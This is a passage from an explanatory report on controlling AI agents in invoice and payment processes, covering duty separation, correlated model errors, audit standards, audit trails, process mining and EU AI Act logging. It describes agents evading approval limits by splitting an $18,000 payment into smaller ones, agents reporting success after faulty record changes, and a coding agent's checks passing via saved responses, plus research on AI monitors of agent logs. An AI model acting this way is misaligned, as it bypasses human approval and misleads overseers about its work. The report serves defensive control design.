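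| 2. Read the invoice | Invoice agent | Clerk, for doubtful readings only | Invoice agent | Process owner and a systems administrator |
| 3. Match it to the order and the goods received | Invoice agent | Buyer for price differences, receiving dock for missing goods | Matching software | Process owner and financial controller |
| 4. Code it and post it in the ledger | Invoice agent | Accountant, for doubtful codes only | Ledger software | Process owner and financial controller |
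| 5. Release the payment | Payment agent | Treasurer, plus a director above a set amount | Bank's payment system | Finance director and a systems administrator |

The invoice agent has three steps because a person or another system controls the steps on either side, and errors in reading and coding are usually easy to correct before payment. No agent appears in the last column. An agent may well notice that a rule produces too many false alarms and suggest a better one, but people should decide whether to adopt it.

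The treasurer doesn't appear in the last column either. COSO recommends separating the power to configure AI from the power to approve its output, and the reason applies to people as much as to agents. A treasurer who could raise the payment limit would no longer need the director's signature.

A small company may not have enough people to fill every role in this table. It could combine several of the roles for steps 2 to 4 and assign steps 1 and 5 to different people.

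### Payments just under the limit

Suppose a payment agent can release up to $5,000 on its own and needs the treasurer's approval for anything larger. An $18,000 invoice is due today and the treasurer is away. The agent could send four payments of $4,500, each within the limit, and pay the supplier on time without anyone's approval.

Employees have long split purchases to stay under approval limits, often because they found the approval process a nuisance. KPMG warns that agents that prioritize finishing their task may exploit loopholes or override controls. It gives no example of an agent splitting a payment, so it is hard to say how common this would be. But an agent told to pay on time, with a limit on each payment, could easily meet both requirements by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

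The payment system should enforce the limit, and the limit should apply to something the agent can't divide. If it applies to the total on the invoice, all four payments need the treasurer's approval.

A weekly limit for each supplier is a useful addition because a supplier might send several invoices for one order. With a weekly limit of $5,000, the agent could send the first $4,500 but would need approval for the next payment. The limit also produces false alarms. If a caterer bills $1,200 every day, the treasurer would have to review a payment each Friday, so the company might set a higher weekly limit for that supplier.

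The system has to count payments by all agents together. Otherwise, four agents with a $5,000 limit each can pay the $18,000 invoice without any of them exceeding its limit. An agent that creates helpers can split the invoice in the same way. If it can also create suppliers, it can get round a supplier limit too, which is another reason to keep steps 1 and 5 apart.

### Do separate agents count as separate duties?

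Separate agents can meet part of the purpose of segregation of duties if each has its own access and information. Suppose the supplier-records agent reads email but can't make payments, while the payment agent can prepare payments but never sees email and can use only accounts a clerk has confirmed. A forged email might fool the supplier-records agent but can't reach the payment agent. This protection works even if both agents run on the same model, because it depends on what each one can do and see.

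The argument against counting two agents as separate approvers is that they can make the same mistake without communicating. Two employees usually have to agree to commit a fraud together, but two agents that read the same misleading document may both accept it because they reason alike.

Evidence suggests that switching to another company's model reduces this problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

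After allowing for other differences, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity may reflect faulty questions, since accurate models will seem to make the same mistake when the answer key is wrong.

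Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always go wrong together. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

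The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Agreement was also weaker evidence of correctness than it looked, since the models all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

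Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. The result also held when the task was to compare the quality of two answers. None of these tasks involved invoices, and Kohli used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the findings by Kim and colleagues give little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be less alike.

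As a rough illustration, suppose two agents in a payments office each miss 20% of wrong payments. If their errors were independent, only 4% of wrong payments would get past both. With a correlation of 0.39, about 10% would (0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8). The second agent still halves the misses, so it may be well worth its cost, but a company that assumed independence would get more than twice as many misses as it expected.

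The correlation may be much higher for fraud, since both agents may read the same forged email. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model marks another's work. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Comparing the outputs of independent models has become a popular way to check AI. COSO recommends it, and *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, which introduces a framework from FEI, an association of financial executives, lists it among its four approaches. This check is reasonable, but a company should measure how often its chosen models make the same mistakes before treating them as independent.

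People also make shared mistakes, as the three approvers of Citibank's Revlon payment did. Kohli's measure for the human annotators was 5.8 votes on the same items, so their errors overlapped too, though apparently much less than the models' did.

A company can therefore count two agents as separate parties for access, provided that neither can use the other's powers, but it shouldn't count their approvals as independent judgements. If a second approval is meant to catch mistakes in the first, the second party needs different evidence, such as a call to the supplier or a record from the bank. A person can provide this, and sometimes ordinary software can too. For example, a program can check whether the account holder's name at the bank matches the supplier's name, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the email was.

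### What US financial-reporting rules require

Some of these controls are a legal matter for companies listed in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and larger companies also need an opinion from an outside auditor. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

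AS 2201 requires the auditor to test whether a control would work if people carried it out as intended, and whether they do. The person performing the control must have the necessary authority and competence. A reviewer who can see an agent's payments but can't reject them lacks the authority, and probably lacks the competence too if they have never learned what a normal delivery record looks like.

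The standard ranks four ways of testing a control, from the one that usually provides the least evidence to the one that provides the most: asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, so an auditor would not accept just a treasurer's assurance that they read every payment. A column of approval stamps would be better evidence, but still weaker than repeating some of the reviews.

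Even repeating the review has a weakness when errors are rare. If an auditor rechecks 25 approved payments and finds them all correct, the reviewer might still have approved a wrong one just as readily. Planting some false invoices would test more directly whether the reviewer catches errors.

Like GAO, AS 2201 allows for another control where a company has too few staff to separate duties, but the auditor has to judge whether it is effective. To make up for a serious gap, the other control must be precise enough to catch an error that matters to the accounts. If that means an error of $1 million, a monthly budget review that covers only differences above $2 million can't make up for letting an agent both change bank details and make payments. AS 2201 judges a weakness by what could reasonably happen, so the gap counts even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

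However, a clean audit shows little about smaller losses. A $20,000 payment to a fraudster may be far too small to affect a large company's accounts, so its controls could satisfy the auditor and still let several such payments through each year.

AS 2201, which dates from 2007, generally treats an automated control as lower in risk than one that depends on a person, if the company controls its computer systems well. This makes sense for a program that compares two totals the same way every time. An agent is also automated, but it can judge the same invoice differently on two occasions, so an auditor who tested it like ordinary software could easily test too little. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the American Institute of CPAs has published advice for auditors on how AI differs from standard automation. The advice also recommends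 finding out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI.

Regulators have so far added few rules. EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026) reports that SEC staff want companies to have people with suitable expertise governing AI, and want auditors to consider a company's use of AI when they assess risk. In June, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the technology was changing too quickly for detailed rules. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Dusza pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance. The PCAOB has asked for comments on how to update its standards for AI. It is also setting up a process for auditors to consult it on new questions, according to CalCPA, California's society of accountants.

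Dusza was also concerned that employees at every level can now build AI tools, whereas a small group used to control changes to financial systems. An employee could give an agent access to the ledger without anyone considering which duties the agent combines. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warns that "invisible AI" inside ordinary business software can change how work is routed and reviewed. A company can't divide the duties of an agent it doesn't know about, so the list of bots that COSO recommended in 2024 now needs to include agents added by software updates.

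A company that buys an agent from a vendor still has to check what the agent is able to do. Companies often depend on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines a service provider's financial controls, but KPMG cautions that a standard report may not cover the risks of agents. On 3 December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on the responsible use of super intelligence (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl said that managers remain responsible for the accounts and the controls, and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor. So a company that switches on a payment agent in its accounting software, for example, has to check whether the same agent can change a supplier's bank details.

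## What must the audit trail record, and how can it be checked?

Suppose a company paid invoice 2041 in March, and an auditor asks why in September. If a bot made the payment, the auditor needs the version of the bot's script, the invoice and the data the bot looked up. The script might pay any invoice whose total equals the order total. Running the same version on the same data gives the same result, so these records explain the payment. The auditor can also change the invoice total and see whether the bot would have stopped.

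The company has to record what an agent received and did at the time, because rerunning the agent later can't establish what it did. An agent may act differently when it repeats a task. In the clinic experiment by Schulz's team, for example, the agent's results differed between two rounds with the same patients and instructions. A rerun may also be impossible, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model or the company may have changed the documents that the agent searched.

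### What to record when an agent does the work

For an agent, the audit trail needs at least seven things that a bot's log often leaves out.

| What to record | Example for a payment | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instruction version | The exact model, with version 14 of the instructions | Software that runs the agent |
| Data seen | The invoice, the order and any emails the agent opened | Systems that supplied the data |
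| Tools called | Each search or update, with the reply or error message | The tools' own logs |
| Authority used | The agent's login, its payment limit and the approval it relied on | System that controls access |
| Alternatives rejected | Treating the invoice as a duplicate | The agent's account, plus failed and unused tool calls |
| What the approver saw | The exact screen, and when the approver opened it | Approval software |
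| What was then executed | The amount and the receiving account | The bank |

COSO asks for similar technical records, though its aim is "traceability, not paperwork".

Changing an agent's instructions can change the process as much as rewriting a bot's script. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) argues that instructions increasingly define the process, and that companies should version them as carefully as process models. If an agent began accepting late deliveries on 3 March, the auditor should be able to see whether somebody edited its instructions on 2 March.

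The company needs to know both what the approver saw and what the bank executed, because the two can differ. In the Revlon case, a saved copy of the screen would show that the warning gave no amount, a detail that a log entry reading "approved by three people" would leave out.

Rejected alternatives are the hardest to record reliably, because the agent may be the only source. But some leave other evidence. If the agent tried to pay $9,000, was refused for exceeding a limit, and then paid $5,400, the payment system should have a record of the refusal.

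### One payment as an event log

Here is an invented log for invoice 2041, in which everything went well.

| Time, 4 March | Step | Done by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Read | Invoice agent, instructions version 14 | 60 chairs, $5,400, account ending 6620; copy of invoice saved |
| 10:32 | Match | Matching software, called by the invoice agent | Order 881 and the delivery note both show 60 chairs |
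| 10:33 | Code and post | Ledger software, on the invoice agent's proposal | Office furniture; agent rejected a possible duplicate, invoice 2038, because the order numbers differ |
| 14:05 | Review | Treasurer | Saw the amount, the supplier and an account that a clerk had confirmed by phone; approved after 70 seconds |
| 14:06 | Pay | Payment agent, using the treasurer's approval | Bank confirmed $5,400 to account ending 6620 |

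This log has enough detail, unlike a basic event log, for an auditor to judge whether each decision was sensible, if the company has also kept the documents the decision was based on.

### From the log to the actual process

Process mining software uses event logs to reconstruct how people and programs did the work. It usually starts with discovery, which means mapping the process from the log alone. According to van der Aalst's *Process Mining and RPA*, most commercial tools first draw a map showing which step directly followed which, and how often.

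Suppose the company processed 1,000 invoices in March and the software found that they took four routes. The last column of the table gives each route's "fitness", which measures how closely the route follows the intended process.

| Route | Invoices | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Read, match, code, review, pay | 880 | 1.00 |
| Read, code, review, pay | 50 | 0.89 |
| Read, match, code, pay | 10 | 0.89 |
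| Read, match, code, review, code again, review again, pay | 60 | 0.83 |

The map would have an arrow from reading to coding, labelled 50, for the skipped matches, and another from coding to payment, labelled 10, for the missing approvals. The company never intended either path, and the software would find both without anyone having to suspect them first.

Conformance checking then compares each case with the process as the company intended it to run. One common way to calculate fitness is:

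fitness = 1 − d / (L + M)

Here d is the number of steps logged for the case that don't belong in the intended process, plus the number of required steps that are missing. L is the number of steps logged for the case, and M is the number of steps in the shortest permitted route. If nothing in the log matched the intended process, d would equal L + M and fitness would be 0.

The five steps logged for invoice 2041 match the five in the intended process, so its fitness is 1 − 0/10, or 1. If invoice 2057 went straight from reading to coding, it would have four steps in the log and one missing, so its fitness would be 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

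A score of 0.89 may look quite good for an invoice that the company paid without checking whether the goods had arrived. The average fitness across all 1,000 invoices is even more misleading. It is about 0.98, although 50 invoices had no match and ten had no approval.

The 60 invoices that the treasurer sent back for a new cost code score lowest. The checkpoint worked, but the formula counts the second coding and the second review as two extra steps. The company can correct this by adding the return route to its process model, and these invoices would then score 1.

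It can also give important steps more weight. If a missing match counts as ten differences, d becomes 10 for invoice 2057, and L + M becomes 18 (four steps in the log, four ordinary steps in the process and ten for the match). Fitness falls to 0.44. But a manager could choose weights that make the process look good. Reporting "50 payments without a match" is simpler and harder to misread.

### Finding weak or missing checkpoints

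The ten invoices that went straight from coding to payment are the most urgent, because they show that the payment agent can bypass the approval gate. The auditor should find out how. Perhaps the treasurer had given the agent a standing approval for the electricity bill, which would be harmless if the company knew about it. Or perhaps the agent's login also worked on the bank's older payment system.

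Frequent rework can show where an earlier checkpoint might help. If the treasurer keeps sending back wrong cost codes, the company is using its last check before payment to catch mistakes that an accountant could catch sooner. The break-even rule still determines whether an extra check is worthwhile. If 45 of the 60 returned invoices are for repairs by one contractor, rewriting one instruction will probably help more than hiring a reviewer.

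Very fast approvals suggest that a person is present but not checking. Suppose the treasurer approved 700 payments within five seconds of opening them. Many may have been familiar monthly bills that needed little thought. The speed would be much more worrying if the 700 included most of the first payments to new accounts, because nobody can compare an account number with a call record in five seconds. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, people took about four minutes to identify a wrong answer.

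Timing is only a clue to how carefully someone reviewed a payment, though. A treasurer who opens a payment and goes to lunch before approving it will appear to have spent a long time checking it. Planting a few false invoices among the payments the treasurer approves quickly would show whether they were catching errors.

Process mining often examines finished cases, but van der Aalst notes that software can also check conformance while a case is running, so that people can act as soon as the case departs from the model. Here the software could have held invoice 2057 before payment, which would have made the check a preventive control instead of a detective one.

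### What the log leaves out

A payment can have a perfect fitness score of 1 and still be wrong. If a fraudster changes a supplier's account number with a convincing email, the agent may read, match, code and pay the next invoice in exactly the intended order.

Process mining also covers only the events that reached the log. If an agent pays through a system that doesn't report to the log, the payment won't appear on the map, and a missing approval won't be counted. The company can catch this by checking that each payment on the bank statement has an approval. A clerk's phone call may not reach the log either, but recording its time, number and result takes a minute and lets the company see what it would lose if it removed the clerk.

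If an agent fails to act, such as by not chasing a supplier's refund, the audit trail may contain no record of the failure. The company could find missed refunds by listing returned goods with no refund after 30 days.

Agents also make checking harder because they can find new, valid routes. Suppose a supplier sends one monthly statement for 12 deliveries, and the agent matches all 12 at once, before opening the separate invoices. The intended process puts reading before matching, so the software reports 12 deviations. A manager who gets many alarms like this may start to ignore them.

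It would help to check the audit trail against rules instead of an exact order of steps. Calvanese and colleagues contrast BPMN, a notation that specifies the exact order of activities, with DECLARE, a language that only limits what may happen. A payments office could use rules such as "no payment without an earlier match for the same delivery" and "nobody approves their own order". The agent that handled the monthly statement would pass both rules, while invoice 2057 would still fail.

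An agent might follow every rule and still do something foolish that nobody foresaw. Calvanese and colleagues suggest that software could also infer rules from the records of agents that behave well. That could save work, but someone has to decide which agents behave well. If every agent had skipped the phone call for a year, the rules it inferred might leave the call out.

They also distinguish a change made for a single case from one that persists. If the agent uses a new route once, the process owner may only need to check that the result was right. If it uses the route every month, the owner should decide whether to make it part of the process or forbid it.

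### Research on observing agents

Developers already have tools that record an agent's calls, costs and errors. Vu and colleagues point out that these tools mainly help engineers examine individual runs. The tools often lack common names for the steps, so process mining software can't readily compare thousands of runs. Van der Aalst describes a similar problem with recordings of office workers, whose clicks and keystrokes must be grouped into activities before anyone can learn much from them.

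Vu and colleagues propose a format with separate events for a user's message, the start and finish of an agent's work, a call to the AI model, the use of a tool and a handover to another agent. It also records the model's version, the exact input to each tool, the cost and any available reasoning. It follows an existing standard, so companies can use it with ordinary process mining software. A payments office would still have to add a record of the authority the agent used and what the approver saw.

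Researchers tested the format on a simulated coffee shop with four agents, which took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen people from industry used the shop for an hour and produced 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures. Conformance checking found orders in which an agent never calculated the total. In other cases, the barista agent did not estimate the preparation time and later remade part of the order.

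The software also compared similar orders that went through different steps. In 13 cases the barista agent estimated the time before making the drink, and in four it didn't, but all the customers got their drinks. Software can find such a difference, but a person has to decide whether it matters. A missing time estimate may only annoy a customer, while a missing total could lead the shop to charge the wrong amount.

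When asked which findings were most valuable, 78% of participants chose the comparison of routes and 44% chose the compliance checks. Most (83%) reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. But Vu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and participants knew they were looking at a demonstration. All four agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and newer models may skip fewer steps.

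Other researchers look at variation more directly. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) applies process mining to differences in agents' behaviour. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) turns several runs of an agent into event logs and draws a single map from them. It groups model calls that share the same standing instructions, so nobody has to label the steps by hand. A company could draw such a map before it removes a checkpoint. If an agent handles the same awkward invoice 20 times and checks the delivery record in only 14 runs, the map will show where the other six diverged.

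### Logs that link several objects

A log with one case per invoice omits events that don't belong to an invoice, such as a change to the supplier's bank details. The format by Vu and colleagues records each conversation as one case, on the assumption that the conversation stays on one request. If a clerk asks an agent about three invoices in one conversation, the steps for all three end up in the same case.

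An object-centric log avoids having to choose a single kind of case. Van der Aalst explains that each event in such a log can refer to any number of objects. Here are four invented events from the weeks around invoice 2041:

| Date | Event | Linked objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Supplier-records agent proposes a new account | Supplier 17, account 6620, email 302 |
| 2 March | Clerk confirms the account by phone | Supplier 17, account 6620 |
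| 4 March | Payment agent pays | Supplier 17, account 6620, invoice 2041 |
| 18 March | Payment agent pays | Supplier 17, account 6620, invoices 2090 and 2091 |

If the supplier later reports that account 6620 isn't theirs, the company can find every payment to it, the email behind the change and the clerk who confirmed it. It can also search for all payments to accounts that nobody confirmed by phone. Neither search is possible in a log that starts when the invoice arrives.

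The links also prevent double counting. The object-centric log records the payment of 18 March as one event, linked to both invoices. An invoice log would show it twice, and a careless analyst might conclude that the company paid twice.

Vu and colleagues note that object-centric standards still lack fields for an agent's reasoning and costs. A separate format for systems of agents records each agent's role and organisation. They think companies could combine these with their own format, but leave a combined log of human and agent work to future research. Each system also has to use the same identifiers. If the bank's file has only an account number and the ledger only a supplier number, somebody must keep a reliable link between the two.

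### Why an agent's own account is not enough

An agent's explanation of its work is a claim, and an auditor needs other evidence to check it. One participant in the coffee shop study wanted a generated paragraph on why the final result had appeared. Such a paragraph would be convenient and could point an auditor to the right email or policy.

An agent's report can leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. In the simulated office cases that Li and colleagues studied, some agents changed a record incorrectly and then reported success. In a payments office, an agent might fail to find the delivery note but still report "invoice checked and ready to pay", giving the treasurer no reason to look further.

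The reasoning that an agent writes while it works may be more useful than an explanation it writes months later. Vu and colleagues caution that some models produce no such reasoning, and others make it available only with certain settings. Without it, an auditor may see that the agent skipped a step but not why. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not include everything that influenced the agent, so the company should store the tool calls too.

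In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a way to base oversight on the underlying evidence. They wanted to know whether an AI monitor could find the decisions that a user ought to check and point to the evidence for them. They built three tests from software projects, each with 100 tasks:

- In the first, they deleted important rules from a program's specification, and the monitor had to identify what the program did without instructions.
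- In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its specification but still passed its existing tests.
- The third used real sessions with coding agents. The monitor saw the record up to the moment when a user objected to something, and had to find the decision that the user was about to object to.

Sun and colleagues compared giving the monitor the original record with giving it a version organised by ordinary code, without AI. For the sessions, this code grouped each request with the agent's action and the response, and kept a link to the source. The table gives average scores across eight AI models, where 1 is perfect.

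| Test | Identifying the decision: original, organised | Finding the evidence: original, organised |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rules | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.48 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.41, 0.56 |
| Users' later objections | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.56 |

Organising the record helped in all three tests, usually more with finding the evidence than with understanding the decision. This makes sense because a monitor can have the right two documents side by side and still misread them. With the organised record, one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was better at finding evidence of what users objected to but slightly worse at describing the decision.

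Even the best monitoring models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, found a relevant piece of evidence in only 61% of the real sessions, and one correct piece was enough to count. Across three of the models, when the monitor had the original record, the share fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest third to about 53%. A company that simply records more may therefore make the important decision harder to find.

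Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service passed only because the software reused saved responses instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only with the added review. A payments agent could make the same mistake by confirming an account against last month's answer from the bank. Five chosen examples can't show how often the method works. The three tests covered only software, and none measured whether people made better decisions with the organised record. For payments, the code that organises the record may be easier to write, because orders, invoices and accounts already have numbers that link them.

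### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the systems work in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log's contents open. It sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Those logs must record the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For an agent that screens job applicants, the Act doesn't specify whether the log must include the alternatives the agent rejected or what the approver saw on screen.

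Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider that supplies the system to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor the system's operation. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, still includes the provider's duty to keep logs.

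Whether a business process is covered depends on what the AI is used for. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and essential services. For essential services, artificialintelligenceact.eu lists decisions on public benefits, checks on a person's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A system in one of the eight areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow task.

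An agent that pays suppliers would probably not be high-risk, because paying invoices isn't on the list, but it could be if it also decides whether a self-employed customer may buy on credit. The rule on benefits covers reclaiming them as well as granting them, so an agent doing Robodebt's work in the EU would probably need logs. The original Robodebt software might not need them, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt applied a fixed formula.

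A company might not avoid the duty by splitting the work among several agents. According to a passage quoted by the AI governance company Enzai, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) apply the rules to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads job applications, another scores them and a third sends the rejections, the company should expect to assess all three together. The final wording of the guidelines may differ.

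None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates:

| System | Start date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
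| Intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if its design hasn't changed |

Relying on the exemption for older systems would be risky for a company that expects to keep updating its agent. The company might replace the agent's model every few months, and it isn't obvious which replacements would count as a significant change in design.

Six months is also a short time for investigating a payment. If a fraudster changes a supplier's account in January and the real supplier complains in August, a company that deletes its logs after six months will have lost the record of the change. People affected by Robodebt had a similar problem with old payslips. A payments office should keep the record of an account change for at least as long as it uses the account, and then for as long as anyone could reasonably dispute a payment to it.

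### Full logs, privacy and cost

A complete log can contain far more personal information than the payment itself. To settle one invoice, an agent might open an employee's medical claim, a manager's private email and the home address of a self-employed builder. If the company copies everything the agent saw into a central log, the information can leak from there too. Vu and colleagues recommend collecting no more data than necessary, but auditors want to see exactly what the agent saw.

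The company can reduce the conflict by storing a link to each document and a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. This lets the auditor confirm which version the agent read, without keeping a second copy in the log. However, somebody must keep the original for as long as the log, because a fingerprint can't restore a deleted email.

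Access can differ by purpose too. A process analyst needs the steps and times but not the builder's address, while a fraud investigator may need the address as well. The company could replace names with codes in the analyst's version and require a second person's approval before anyone looks up the names.

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost of an audit trail. In the coffee shop study, the agents processed about 4.3 million tokens (pieces of text, each roughly three-quarters of a word) in 371 cases. That is about 11,600 tokens per case, or perhaps 50 kilobytes of plain text. At the same rate, 12,000 invoices a year would need about 0.6 gigabytes, though scanned documents and screenshots would add to this.

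Reading it all would cost much more, because the same 11,600 tokens are about 8,700 words, which would take a person more than half an hour per order. Much of this is probably repetition, since software often resends an agent's instructions to the model with each call. The models themselves wrote only about 400 words per order. A sensible system would store the full record but give reviewers a short version with links, and would keep the full record longer for large payments and changes to bank details than for routine cost codes.

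Employers can also use the logged times that reveal careless approvals to rank reviewers by speed or to discipline them. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and they would be wise to do the same for any log that times approvals. If a treasurer learns that approvals under ten seconds count against them, they can leave each payment open for 11 seconds without reading it, and the company loses one of its few signs that the checkpoint is failing.

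## Who answers for the result?

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a company to ask for payment to a new account. The supplier-records agent proposes the change. The clerk is supposed to phone the supplier before approving it, but approves it without calling. A week later the payment agent prepares a $20,000 payment to the new account, the treasurer releases it, and the money disappears. The audit trail records every step, but people can still argue about who is accountable, because "accountable" has at least four meanings.

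| Meaning | Who, in this case | The question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the step | The two agents | None, because software can't answer for itself; engineers have to read the logs |
| Approving the step | The clerk and the treasurer | What did you see, and did you check it? |
| Answering for the whole process | The process owner | Why was one skipped call enough to lose the money? |
| Paying for the harm | The company | How much can it recover from the bank, an insurer or the agent's vendor? |

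People arguing about blame often switch from one meaning to another. The clerk approved the change without calling, and should answer for that. Letting the supplier database accept an approval with no record of a call was a choice about the process, so the process owner should answer for it, even if the owner never saw the email. The company, rather than the clerk or the owner, will normally bear the $20,000 loss, and will usually still owe the real supplier.

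Many companies record such duties in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. The chart doesn't show who pays if something goes wrong. Companies also tend to fill it in task by task, so it can list an accountable person for each of the five payment steps but nobody for the payment as a whole.

An agent can do a step, but it can't pay for a mistake or be fired for it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to a supervising agent leaves open who answers for that agent. A department is little better, because its members can each assume that a colleague is watching. A payments office would do better to record one named person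 for each agent.

### The case for a single process owner

After the $20,000 loss, the head of procurement can say that the treasurer should have noticed a new account. The treasurer can reply that procurement had marked the account as confirmed. Both may have followed their own department's procedure. A process owner can't blame another department, so they have a reason to look at the handover between the two.

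Split budgets are another reason to have a single owner. In the earlier bank-details example, checking every change saved far more than it cost. But if the cost falls on procurement's budget and the saving appears in the treasurer's, the head of procurement has little reason to pay for the checks. Somebody who answers for the whole process can see that they are worth the cost.

The title means little unless the owner can stop the agent. If something looks wrong at seven on a Friday evening, the owner should be able to freeze payments without first persuading the IT department. The owner will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so it makes sense to let several people stop the agent but only the owner or a named deputy restart it. Some stops will be mistakes, and some suppliers will get their money late. IMDA recommends a similar default for approvals, in which the system blocks an action when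 it can't reach the human supervisor.

The owner also needs to see every step, including those that run on other companies' systems. In the example, the owner would need to be able to work back from the bank's confirmation to the forged email. An owner who sees only a monthly total would learn of the fraud when the real supplier complained.

Control over changes is easier to overlook, because a new model or a lower confidence threshold can remove a check without anyone editing the official procedure. The owner should be able to refuse these changes, but doesn't have to make them or understand the code.

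One objection is that no one person can understand the whole process. Paying a supplier may involve procurement, a warehouse, accounting, the treasury, an AI vendor and a bank. An owner who signs for work they don't understand is in much the same position as Knight Capital's chief executive, whose certificate did not fix the firm's controls.

The usual answer is to share the duties but keep one final owner. IMDA gives an example from PwC Singapore, where three agents draft sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, an engineering team builds the system and manages model changes, and subject specialists check the drafts. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for making sure people oversee it. The owner needs to know who understands each part and what each part relies on the others to do.

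PwC describes its own arrangement without giving results, and a draft report is much easier to correct than a payment. Sharing the duties also leaves the owner dependent on what others report. One remedy is for the owner to follow a few cases a month from start to finish and ask to see the evidence at each step. Checking ten payments would show little about the error rate, but it could well reveal that nobody records the phone calls.

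A very large process may still be too much for one owner. The company could then split it at a point where one part hands the next something it can check, such as a list of confirmed supplier accounts. Somebody above the owners of both parts has to answer for that handover. The lawyers and auditors who check the process shouldn't report to its owner, who may be under pressure to deliver savings, as officials were in Robodebt.

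### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a common mistake in assigning accountability. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been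 causing problems for weeks, but the managers had kept the reactor running.

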